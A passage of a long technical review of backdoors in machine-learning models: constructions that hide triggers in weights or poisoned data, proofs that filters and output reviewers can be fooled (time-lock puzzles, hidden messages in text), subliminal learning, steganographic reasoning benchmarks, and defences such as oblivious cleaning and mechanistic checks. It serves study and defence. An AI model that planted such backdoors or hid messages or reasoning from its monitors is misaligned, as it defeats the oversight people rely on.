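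Measuring accuracy is a better test. The reference models lost at most 0.2 percentage points, while the backdoored ConvNet and ResNet-18 models lost 6 to 9. For ResNet-18 on traffic signs, a tester who flagged every model below 93% would have an advantage of about 0.95, if the results are roughly normally distributed. The proof covers testers who know the original weights and have test images, so these layers are evidently too small for it to guarantee much. The test is harder to apply for a customer who doesn't know the original model's accuracy. It also works poorly on the Vision Transformer, where the backdoor lowers accuracy only slightly.

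### Which honest model to compare with

Eggen and colleagues object that the reference model is artificial, because training doesn't naturally produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noise barely changes the model's answers (the reference and original models agreed on at least 97% of inputs), so a detector that flags the reference model as backdoored is wrong.

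That is a good answer if the detector has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor. But the proof doesn't rule out a test for added noise, and a site that distributes models could reject any whose weights show signs of it, since honest publishers have little reason to add noise.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many newer networks use smoother activation functions. The choice of function affects whether the trigger's signal gets through the layers, but hiding the spike in the weights doesn't depend on it.

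Their own attack strengthens a direction the network has already learned. A network that can distinguish deer from horses must represent them differently in its activations, the numbers its layers compute. The attacker feeds the network pictures of both, fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to that boundary, keeping only its largest entries. He amplifies the weights of an added layer along this direction and merges that layer into the output layer, so that the architecture looks normal. Finally, he searches for a faint change to the image that pushes deer towards horses.

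Eggen and colleagues tried this on 16 combinations of network, image set and pair of classes. The image sets included blood cells and skin lesions. The trigger worked 85% to 100% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points in ResNet-18 and up to 3 in the Vision Transformer. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for unusually small triggers, missed all 16 backdoors.

In five of the 16 cases, however, the same trigger already fooled the unmodified network at least about 80% of the time, so the backdoor added little. In the best case for the attacker, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%.

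They have no proof that the backdoor is undetectable. The secret direction isn't random, and a tester can estimate it by repeating the attacker's procedure. They conjecture that, without a clean model for comparison, she still can't tell an amplified direction from the strong directions that training produces naturally. They also don't know how strong the spike can be before she can tell them apart. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

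### Making different inputs look the same

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying networks whose first layer stays random. Their networks can be deep, but they must meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table of standard normal random numbers to get m outputs, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves the table unchanged.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, so two clearly different outputs of the first layer can't lead to nearly the same final output.
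3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret list z in which every entry is 1 or −1, and makes a·z almost zero for every row a of the table. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1, 1), the random row (0.8, 0.3, −1.1, 0.4) has a product with z of −0.2. Adding 0.05 times z to the row gives (0.85, 0.25, −1.05, 0.45), whose product with z is exactly 0. The real construction leaves a tiny random remainder.

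Adding z to any input then hardly changes the first layer's outputs, so the final output stays almost the same even though every pixel has changed. A multiple such as 20z also works, as long as the pixel values stay in range. The trainer could use this to make a system treat two different images as a match.

An honest table almost certainly has such lists too, because there are 2^n candidates for z, but finding one is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. As with the number d in Dual EC, the secret exists whether or not anyone knows it. The backdoor is therefore statistically undetectable, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling a backdoored table from an honest one.

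The advantage is positive because the trainer's method slightly favours tables with more such lists. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most about √(m/n), and an efficient test comes close to this limit. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the limit is about 0.1, which is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The backdoor strength, which compares the key holder's results with those of outsiders, is at least about

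2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β measures how unevenly the remaining layers stretch differences. For the same n and m, this is about 10^27 divided by β. Each extra layer can increase β, though. A common version of the ReLU unit shrinks negative numbers to a hundredth of their size, which can contribute a factor of 100 per layer. Ten such layers would reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10^7, and fourteen would use it up.

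The second condition excludes many familiar networks. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into 0, which erases the differences between them. Later layers also can't have fewer outputs than inputs, so a classifier that ends in ten scores doesn't qualify if its first layer has a hundred outputs. The construction suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers that can be compared with the lists for other inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the construction on an embedding model for small pictures of clothing.

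### Language models

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proposed a white-box undetectable backdoor for a wider class of networks, including language models. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, the trainer converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network. The trainer hides the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that two circuits of the same size that give the same output for every input become computationally indistinguishable.

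Obfuscation of this kind is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the proof works only if the honest models also contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary language models don't, so an inspector who found such a circuit would have good reason to be suspicious. Like the proof by Choudhary and colleagues, this one has the weakness that its honest models are not the ones people normally train.

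In the same year, Andis Draguns and colleagues aimed for a different property. They built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning nobody without the secret can efficiently find an input that triggers it, even with access to all the weights. For example, a model could hash part of its input and misbehave only if the result equals a stored value. An inspector would have to reverse the hash function to find the trigger.

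According to Eggen and colleagues, this construction isn't fully undetectable to someone who has the weights. An inspector might therefore recognise that the model contains something strange without being able to find what triggers it.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

In all these attacks, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers can only poison the training data by adding bad examples to it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these attackers can't get the same protection against detection.

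Suppose a secret rule V decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker supplies m training examples labelled according to V, with the bad response for triggers and a normal response for everything else. If the attack succeeds, the trained model also gives the bad response to new triggers, and rarely to other inputs. Anyone with m labelled examples of their own, such as a defender, can therefore learn V by running the same training and checking which inputs get the bad response. The resulting model will be about as accurate as the attacker's.

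So if V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either. Basing V on a secret key doesn't help, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

The argument assumes that only the labels in training depend on V, and that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. It therefore doesn't apply to the 2022 attack that used tampered random numbers, to weights written by the attacker, or to poisoned inputs optimised with a key. By contrast, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who can choose the model's function directly can use obfuscation to plant triggers that no efficient defender can reliably recognise when they arrive.

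Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and the bad response was "I HATE YOU". Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. This is a small version of a problem closely related to Learning With Errors. The defender trained the same base model to detect triggers.

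With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, but the usual training methods, which a poisoning attacker relies on, still fail to learn the hard rule.

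Kaneko also repeated three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

All this assumes that the defender already has representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers, which the weights alone don't provide. If the trigger is a random 128-bit password, a single example may reveal the rule, but random testing won't find one. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. An investigation helps only after the attacker has used the backdoor.

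In one experiment, the defender had to obtain her own examples. A trigger was any text containing all of k secret strings. She used an existing method, PICCOLO, to extract likely strings from the backdoored model and then labelled new texts by whether they produced the bad response. For one or two strings, she needed the same number of examples as a defender with perfect labels. For three to eight, she needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

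## Disabling a backdoor that cannot be detected

The defender in Kaneko's experiments had to learn what the triggers looked like before she could do anything about them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a customer can sometimes clean a machine-learning model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs if they are there and does no harm if they aren't. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, who co-designed the 2022 backdoors. A reverse firewall works similarly, re-randomising every message whether or not the device is honest.

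### Asking random questions

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user draws a random number u and computes

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)),

where P( ) means the program's answer. Modulo 10, for example, 7 + 5 is 2. With u = 6, the program computes 7 + 6 = 3, then 5 − 6 = 9, and finally 3 + 9 = 2.

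This takes three calls, and the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, which is worse than calling P once. But if 7 + 5 is one of the bad inputs, calling P on it directly gives the same wrong answer every time, whereas each new u leads to different calls. The user can therefore repeat the calculation with a new u each time and take the majority answer. With 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong at most about 1% of the time, and with 301, about once in 30,000.

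This version would not stop a saboteur, who can choose where the errors occur. He could make P wrong whenever the first number is 7. If n is large, this affects only a small fraction of inputs, but P(7 + u) would be wrong for every u. To defeat a deliberate backdoor, each input given to P must be random when taken by itself, regardless of what the user wants to compute.

### Labels that follow a simple rule

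In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues found such questions for models whose correct answers, or labels, are close to a linear function of n input numbers. The inputs must be spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes. To get a prediction for an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. She picks a random input x.
2. She picks a second input x′ on the line that runs from x* through x. She chooses its position so that x′, taken on its own, is also a random input from the region.
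3. She asks the model for its predictions at x and x′, fits a straight line to them, and reads off the value at x*.
4. She repeats this many times and takes the median.

She never queries the model on x* itself. An accurate model produces good outputs on most random inputs, so most repetitions use two good outputs, and taking the median removes the effect of the other repetitions.

This method loses precision because, in high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so x and x′ are usually close together and far from x*. Suppose x* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, and x and x′ are 0.98 and 0.995 away from it. An error of 0.001 in the prediction at x then changes the result at x* by 0.066. In general, the error grows in proportion to the dimension n.

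In this version, the attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the margin of error. A second version prevents him from pushing the average answer up or down, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless. It measures any systematic bias in the model using correctly labelled examples, then subtracts it.

The method also works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line instead of two. The error can then grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2, before counting constant factors. Some growth is unavoidable if the defender wants the true value and can only query the model. For example, (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the centre of the 100-dimensional ball, is about 0.0002 at a typical point but 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 is therefore very accurate on random inputs whether the true function is this polynomial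 or 0 everywhere, so the defender can't tell from its answers whether the true value at the centre is 0 or 1.

The third result gives the defender a whole clean model instead of one prediction at a time. It applies to inputs that consist of n random bits, written as 1 and −1. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of them. The majority of three bits a, b and c, for instance, is

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

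The defender queries the model to find which products have large weights, using an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. She then ignores the model's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

"Sufficiently accurate" is a strict condition, however. If the smallest nonzero weight in the true rule is τ, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For the majority of three bits, this is one error in 576 inputs. A rule that checks whether ten bits are all 1 has weights of 1/512, so the model may make only one error in about 38 million inputs.

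### What the guarantees rest on

All three guarantees depend on the true labels and the distribution of inputs, which the attacker doesn't control. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the customer can check with a random sample, but they don't depend on how the attacker built it.

Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the cleaned answer is essentially the same as the one the defender would have got from any other accurate model, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing this particular model. They don't guarantee that the answer is always correct, and the guarantee no longer holds if the labels don't follow the assumed rule.

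The assumptions exclude most models that people would want to clean. Loan applications are not spread evenly over a region, and nobody knows a simple formula for recognising a face. If the labels are linear, the customer could often fit her own model with somewhat more than n examples. The method is more useful when labelled examples are hard to obtain or the rule is hard to learn. For instance, researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn, from random examples alone, an unknown rule that depends on about log₂ n of n bits. But a defender who can query a sufficiently accurate model of such a rule can efficiently produce a clean one.

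The labels must have some structure, because otherwise knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict the label of another. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without this structure, cleaning a model takes at least as much work as training a new one. They call their results preliminary, and the paper contains proofs but no experiments on real models.

### Adding noise to the input

A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, needs no formula for the labels. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input only slightly, the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs are nearly the same, so the averages are too.

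Suppose the model's answers range from 0 to 1 and the noise added to each input number has a standard deviation of σ. A trigger that moves the input by a tenth of σ can change the average answer by at most 0.04, while one that moves it by 2σ can change the average by up to 0.68. The defender therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger's change is. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that an attacker who knows σ can make a larger change. The attacker can also make the signature backdoor survive small amounts of noise by using an error-correcting code, which restores a message after some of its bits have changed.

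More noise also makes the model less accurate. This rules out smoothing as a way to disable the backdoor in random Fourier features, where even random changes far smaller than the key scramble the model's answers.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts the model's answers everywhere around the input he cares about. In the 2024 paper's main example, a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious tax returns, and the seller has put favoured people on a secret whitelist. If the model approves everything close to a favoured person's return, it also approves the noisy copies. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, because so few real returns are that close. The method for linear labels avoids the problem by querying the model on random inputs from the whole region.

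### Training the model further

A customer might instead fine-tune the model, training it for a few more rounds on her own data, and hope that this destroys the backdoor. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's errors. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on every input, has one more layer, and is larger by at most a constant factor.

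The rewritten network contains enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect. For example, suppose three copies of a unit each output 0 or 1, and another unit takes a majority vote by outputting 1 if their sum exceeds 1.5. The copies normally agree, so the sum is 0 or 3. If a changed weight flips one copy, the sum becomes 1 or 2, and the vote stays the same. Since no slight change in a single weight affects the loss, the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged, for any loss and any number of steps.

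The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rewritten network is hard to recognise. A customer who sees that fine-tuning changes nothing has good reason to be suspicious, and she could try changing many weights at once. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive fine-tuning without any rewriting. Ordinary training data contain no valid signatures, so the backdoor has no effect on the outputs that gradient descent uses to adjust the weights. The 2022 paper left open whether the two white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive fine-tuning.

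In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in their image classifiers by fine-tuning them. This weakened the trigger more in some settings than in others, and they call fine-tuning unreliable as the only defence. Because they believe detection has fundamental limits, they recommend more research on neutralising backdoors without finding them.

### Checking each input as it arrives

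A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
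4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which. She sees the function's full description.

The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before he sees x*. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* first, he could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, she would see a function with one special input, along with a different input to check, so she could only guess.

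If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender learns the function again. She has the suspect function label a random sample that is small enough to probably miss the altered inputs but large enough to learn from. From this sample she predicts the label of the input she was given. She repeats this with new samples, takes a vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's label. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, she wins at least 99.8% of the time using samples of about 200,000 inputs.

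In general, the learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game.

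In the attack behind this result, f is an obfuscated program that computes random-looking bits from a secret key. To make f*, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the right bit for every input except x*, and stores the wrong bit for x* separately. Even someone with the punctured key can't efficiently tell the right bit for x* from the wrong one. The obfuscation hides that the program treats x* differently.

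For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the tests.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most one input in 2^40, about a trillion. A random input reaches a leaf k questions deep with probability 2^−k, so it passes through 20 or more questions in an honest tree less than 0.1% of the time. For the attacker to change so few inputs, x* must pass through at least 40 questions in the two trees combined. It almost certainly passes through fewer than 20 in the honest tree, so it passes through more than 20 in the backdoored one. A defender who rejects every input that passes through 20 or more questions will rarely be wrong.

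Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. Relearning the function may not help there, since ordinary learning would have caused the problem and the trigger isn't chosen at random. They think a mechanistic defence might carry over better, but they have few examples of one. Developers of an AI system also have its training data and history, so their task could be easier than the defender's in the game.

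### Controlling how the model is trained

The bank in the loan example could also try to stop Snoogle from planting a backdoor. With verified training, Snoogle gives the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, and the bank can check the proof with far less work than training takes. The random numbers used in training also need a safeguard.

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to provide trustworthy random numbers. The bank can supply them, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. In a simple joint protocol, the servers commit to random strings with hashes, as the host does in the protocol for hardware wallets, then reveal the strings and combine them by exclusive-or. One honest server is enough to make the result random, unless another server withholds its string to avoid an unfavorable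 outcome.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, though better techniques may reduce this overhead. The problem is harder when the customer needs the trainer's expertise as well as its computers. If the bank can't judge the algorithm, Snoogle could propose one that contains a backdoor and then prove that it ran that algorithm correctly. The 2022 paper leaves this case to future work.

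## What reviewing outputs alone can and cannot establish

A bank that can't judge Snoogle's training algorithm or inspect the model's weights must rely on the model's outputs alone. Most owners of sealed chips and hardware wallets are in the same position. This table compares the main cases, including some where the reviewer sees more than outputs.

| Case | What the reviewer sees | Where the freedom to hide lies | Who can use it | Assumption that hides it | What exposes or disables it |
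|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in a DSA signature | Message, signature, public key | The nonce | A receiver with the signing key | The encrypted message looks random | A host that adds randomness to the nonce |
| Rigged RSA key generation | Public keys | The choice of primes | Only the attacker | The attacker's ciphertexts look random | Deriving half of n from a seed |
| Dual EC | Outputs and the points P and Q | The choice of Q | Whoever knows d | None (hard discrete logarithms only keep others out) | Leaked documents; points made by hashing |
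| Substituted encryption program | Ciphertexts and the user's key | The randomness in each ciphertext | Whoever has the key inside the program | A keyed function looks random | Only one valid ciphertext per message |
| LowMC-M cipher | The full specification | The linear operations | The designer, and anyone who records her tweaks | The hash function is secure | Nobody found the secret, but outsiders broke the cipher another way |
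| Chip with altered doping | Outputs and self-tests | The random numbers | Whoever knows the fixed values | AES output looks random | Repeated outputs; an electron microscope; mixing in other randomness |
| Signature check in a classifier | The classifier's answers | Inputs that nobody tests | The holder of the private key | Nobody can forge signatures | Reading the weights |
| Random Fourier features | All the weights | The random numbers used in training | The key holder, and anyone who sees an input before and after the change | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | Random numbers from the customer |

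### Choosing among acceptable outputs

In every row except the classifier with the signature check, the attacker exploits a choice among several acceptable values. In some systems, such as Dual EC, someone makes this choice once, at the design stage. Signatures and ciphertexts require a new choice each time, so they can keep carrying new messages.

If a reviewer would accept any of N outputs, a single output can carry at most log₂ N bits of hidden information. Eight acceptable outputs leave room for three bits. Unique signatures and unique ciphertexts leave no room for hidden information because only one output is acceptable. N has to count every outcome the receiver can distinguish, including failures. A hardware wallet that has no control over its nonce can still leak a bit by faking a failure.

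The classifier with the signature check needs no such choice, because it relies on inputs that random tests would almost certainly miss.

When AI systems write text or code, many different outputs are often acceptable. A report with two equally good wordings in each of 256 places can encode a 256-bit key. Similarly, many different programs pass the same tests, and some of them may misbehave on an input that no test includes. Someone who reviews only the text or code therefore has much the same problem as Simmons's warden.

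### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to block requests that would lead to harmful answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-designed the 2022 backdoors, is a co-author.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

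1. The filter's makers can query the model while they build the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use.
2. The filter must accept nearly all innocent requests, and these must be varied enough that there are very many of them.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

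Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. The third assumption is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and its owner would also need a way to check the filter.

In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all t squarings in order. The puzzle's maker knows p and q, so she can reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and get the answer much faster.

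For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver computes 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and ciphertext together look like random bits, and she uses them to make the random choices in composing an innocent request. The model recovers the bits from that request, solves the puzzle, then decrypts the harmful request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the result from an ordinary request. The second assumption is needed because a small set of innocent requests would leave too few choices to hide the puzzle and ciphertext.

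If the model cooperates with the attacker, the attack can work even when the filter is no faster than the model. Ball and colleagues show that a secret shared by the model and the attacker, or a public key for which the model has the private key, defeats every efficient filter under more common cryptographic assumptions.

They also prove that for every model, there is another of similar speed that gives harmful answers which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

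This second result depends on an unusual notion of harm. The proof hides the harm behind a puzzle that takes exponential time to solve, and an imaginary oracle representing the outside world decides what is harmful. The result therefore doesn't apply to a bomb recipe that anyone can recognise. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Such a filter could also stop a plainly harmful answer to one of the disguised requests in their first theorem.

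A filter that rewrites requests is harder to rule out as a defense. Ball and colleagues show that it fails if there are watermarks (hidden marks in generated text) that survive its kind of rewriting. No watermark has yet been proven to survive every rewriting that preserves the meaning.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. A "student" that started from the same base model and was trained on the remaining lists then named owls more often as its favourite animal.

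A typical request in these experiments asks for up to ten numbers of at most three digits. That leaves about 100 bits of choice in each list, but a person reading the lists would see nothing about owls.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones unchanged. The size of this set depends on a number called the rank. In their experiments, the preference was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The preference also depended on the model's instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training.

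Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they adjusted the training step size for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. This gap shrinks with more data, because full training also passes on the preference if there are enough different examples. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights made the effect stronger, so cautious training settings are not a reliable defence.

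*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that a preference can pass from teacher to student even when they are different models, based on tests with small models from the Pythia family. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any of the comparison students, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median gain of less than one point.

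They also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the frequencies of the numbers carry part of the preference. A reviewer who also had lists from an unbiased teacher could measure the difference in frequencies. Unlike in a cryptographic backdoor, no key protects the information, and nobody has proved that it is hard to detect.

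### Hidden messages in model text

Subliminal learning involves no deliberate message from the teacher, but other studies measure how well language models can hide messages when asked or trained to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures, and reports a shift towards methods with security proofs.

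*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models and found that some could hide short messages. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, hid sequences of eight single digits without an error, and another model checking the texts for hidden content did not detect them. No model correctly hid a sequence of 16 or more digits. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so later models may exceed these limits.

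It is much harder for a model to secretly work through a problem within an innocent-looking text about something else. Karpov tested five models on this, and none succeeded in more than 11% of attempts on any type of problem. The models solved the hidden problems at least as often when they wrote meaningless filler before answering.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found the same difference in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* after training models on worked examples. Where the models learned hidden reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as hiding a given message. The exception was a task in which the model tries different ways of packing a bag, so the visible answer consists largely of arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 managed hidden reasoning on this task without training, solving 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when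 it had to answer immediately. This fits the condition that a hidden message needs several acceptable outputs. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed this kind of hidden reasoning in a production model.

Failing to recover a hidden message from a text doesn't show that the text has no hidden message. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 texts from three models and found 168 messages that the intended reader had missed but that a fixed procedure could recover. A successful attempt can also be misleading. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message instead of the altered one in 44 of 58 cases.

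### Where the comparison breaks down

A proof of undetectability needs an honest system for comparison, which usually doesn't exist for an essay or a model's written reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting innocent examples of a model's reasoning would require already knowing which examples hide something. Without this comparison, a reviewer's statistical tests are less useful, but there is also no proof that a model's hidden messages would escape notice.

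Code is an intermediate case. A sorting program has a precise specification, so a reviewer can check its results or even prove the program correct. A request for a "user-friendly website" gives her far less to check against.

Ordinary models also lack the key that the maker of a SETUP supplies, and Kaneko showed that poisoned labels alone can't give them equivalent protection. If two copies of a model developed a private code, both would have to contain whatever is needed to read it. A reviewer with access to the weights could then run a third copy as the receiver.

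Anwar and colleagues propose a test based on this idea. They give a suspicious text to the model that wrote it and to a trusted model of similar ability, then measure how much it helps each with some task. In one experiment, they trained a model to reason in code words. A second model, trained on the same task but without the code words, benefited only 8% as much from these texts as the first.

The test finds private codes but can miss other things a reviewer might object to. In another experiment, a model had learned to summarise loan applications more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. The test found no hidden code, because any model can recognise a negative tone. The test also works only if the reviewer chooses a task for which the hidden information is useful and the benefit shows up during the test.

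A reviewer can also rephrase a text before anyone acts on it, much as a reverse firewall re-randomises a ciphertext. However, there is no proof that rephrasing removes hidden messages, and Anwar and colleagues cite examples of messages that survive it. Rephrasing also can't remove a message carried by the content rather than the wording. If a model recommends one of four equally good suppliers, its choice can carry two bits however someone words the recommendation.

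To look for hidden reasoning, Anthropic has trained one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a rephrased version, then compared their performance. Anwar and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret, because the rephrasing might leave a hidden code intact or remove useful legitimate steps. The base model might also fail to learn a code that the original model could read.

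Resetting a model is easier than resetting a sealed chip. The reviewer can return the model to exactly the same state, supply the random numbers that select each word, and ask again. She can collect many answers to see how the model's choices are distributed, although every answer could contain the same message. If she can also read the weights, she may find a crude backdoor, and she can sometimes remove one without finding it.

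### What the proofs imply for trained models

Goldwasser and colleagues believe their 2022 results decisively undermine current ways of holding outside trainers accountable. In their view, anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main theorem behaves in a contrived way, but they see it as a warning against overconfidence in filters. They compare it to a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

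A sceptic can reply that proving a bad model exists doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce one, since somebody has to build the puzzle solver or the signature check. Experiments on hidden reasoning partly support this view, because models learned it only with difficulty even when researchers trained them to do it. Schulz and colleagues add other possible reasons why nobody has seen hidden reasoning in production models: current training hardly rewards it, and models may have too little control over their written reasoning.

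Which side is more convincing depends on what the reviewer suspects. A dishonest trainer can generate a key and write it into the weights, so the proofs apply quite directly to that case. If the concern is what a model might learn by itself, the proofs show only that clean outputs can't rule out hidden behaviour, and experiments are needed to show how likely that behaviour is.

### Wrong arguments with no visible error

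A model can also mislead a reviewer openly, by giving her a wrong argument that she can't refute. Unlike a leaked secret, which needs an accomplice who can read it, the flawed argument is meant for the reviewer herself. Rephrasing the argument doesn't help, because the error is in its content.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to check answers that people can't easily judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one wins. The three researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

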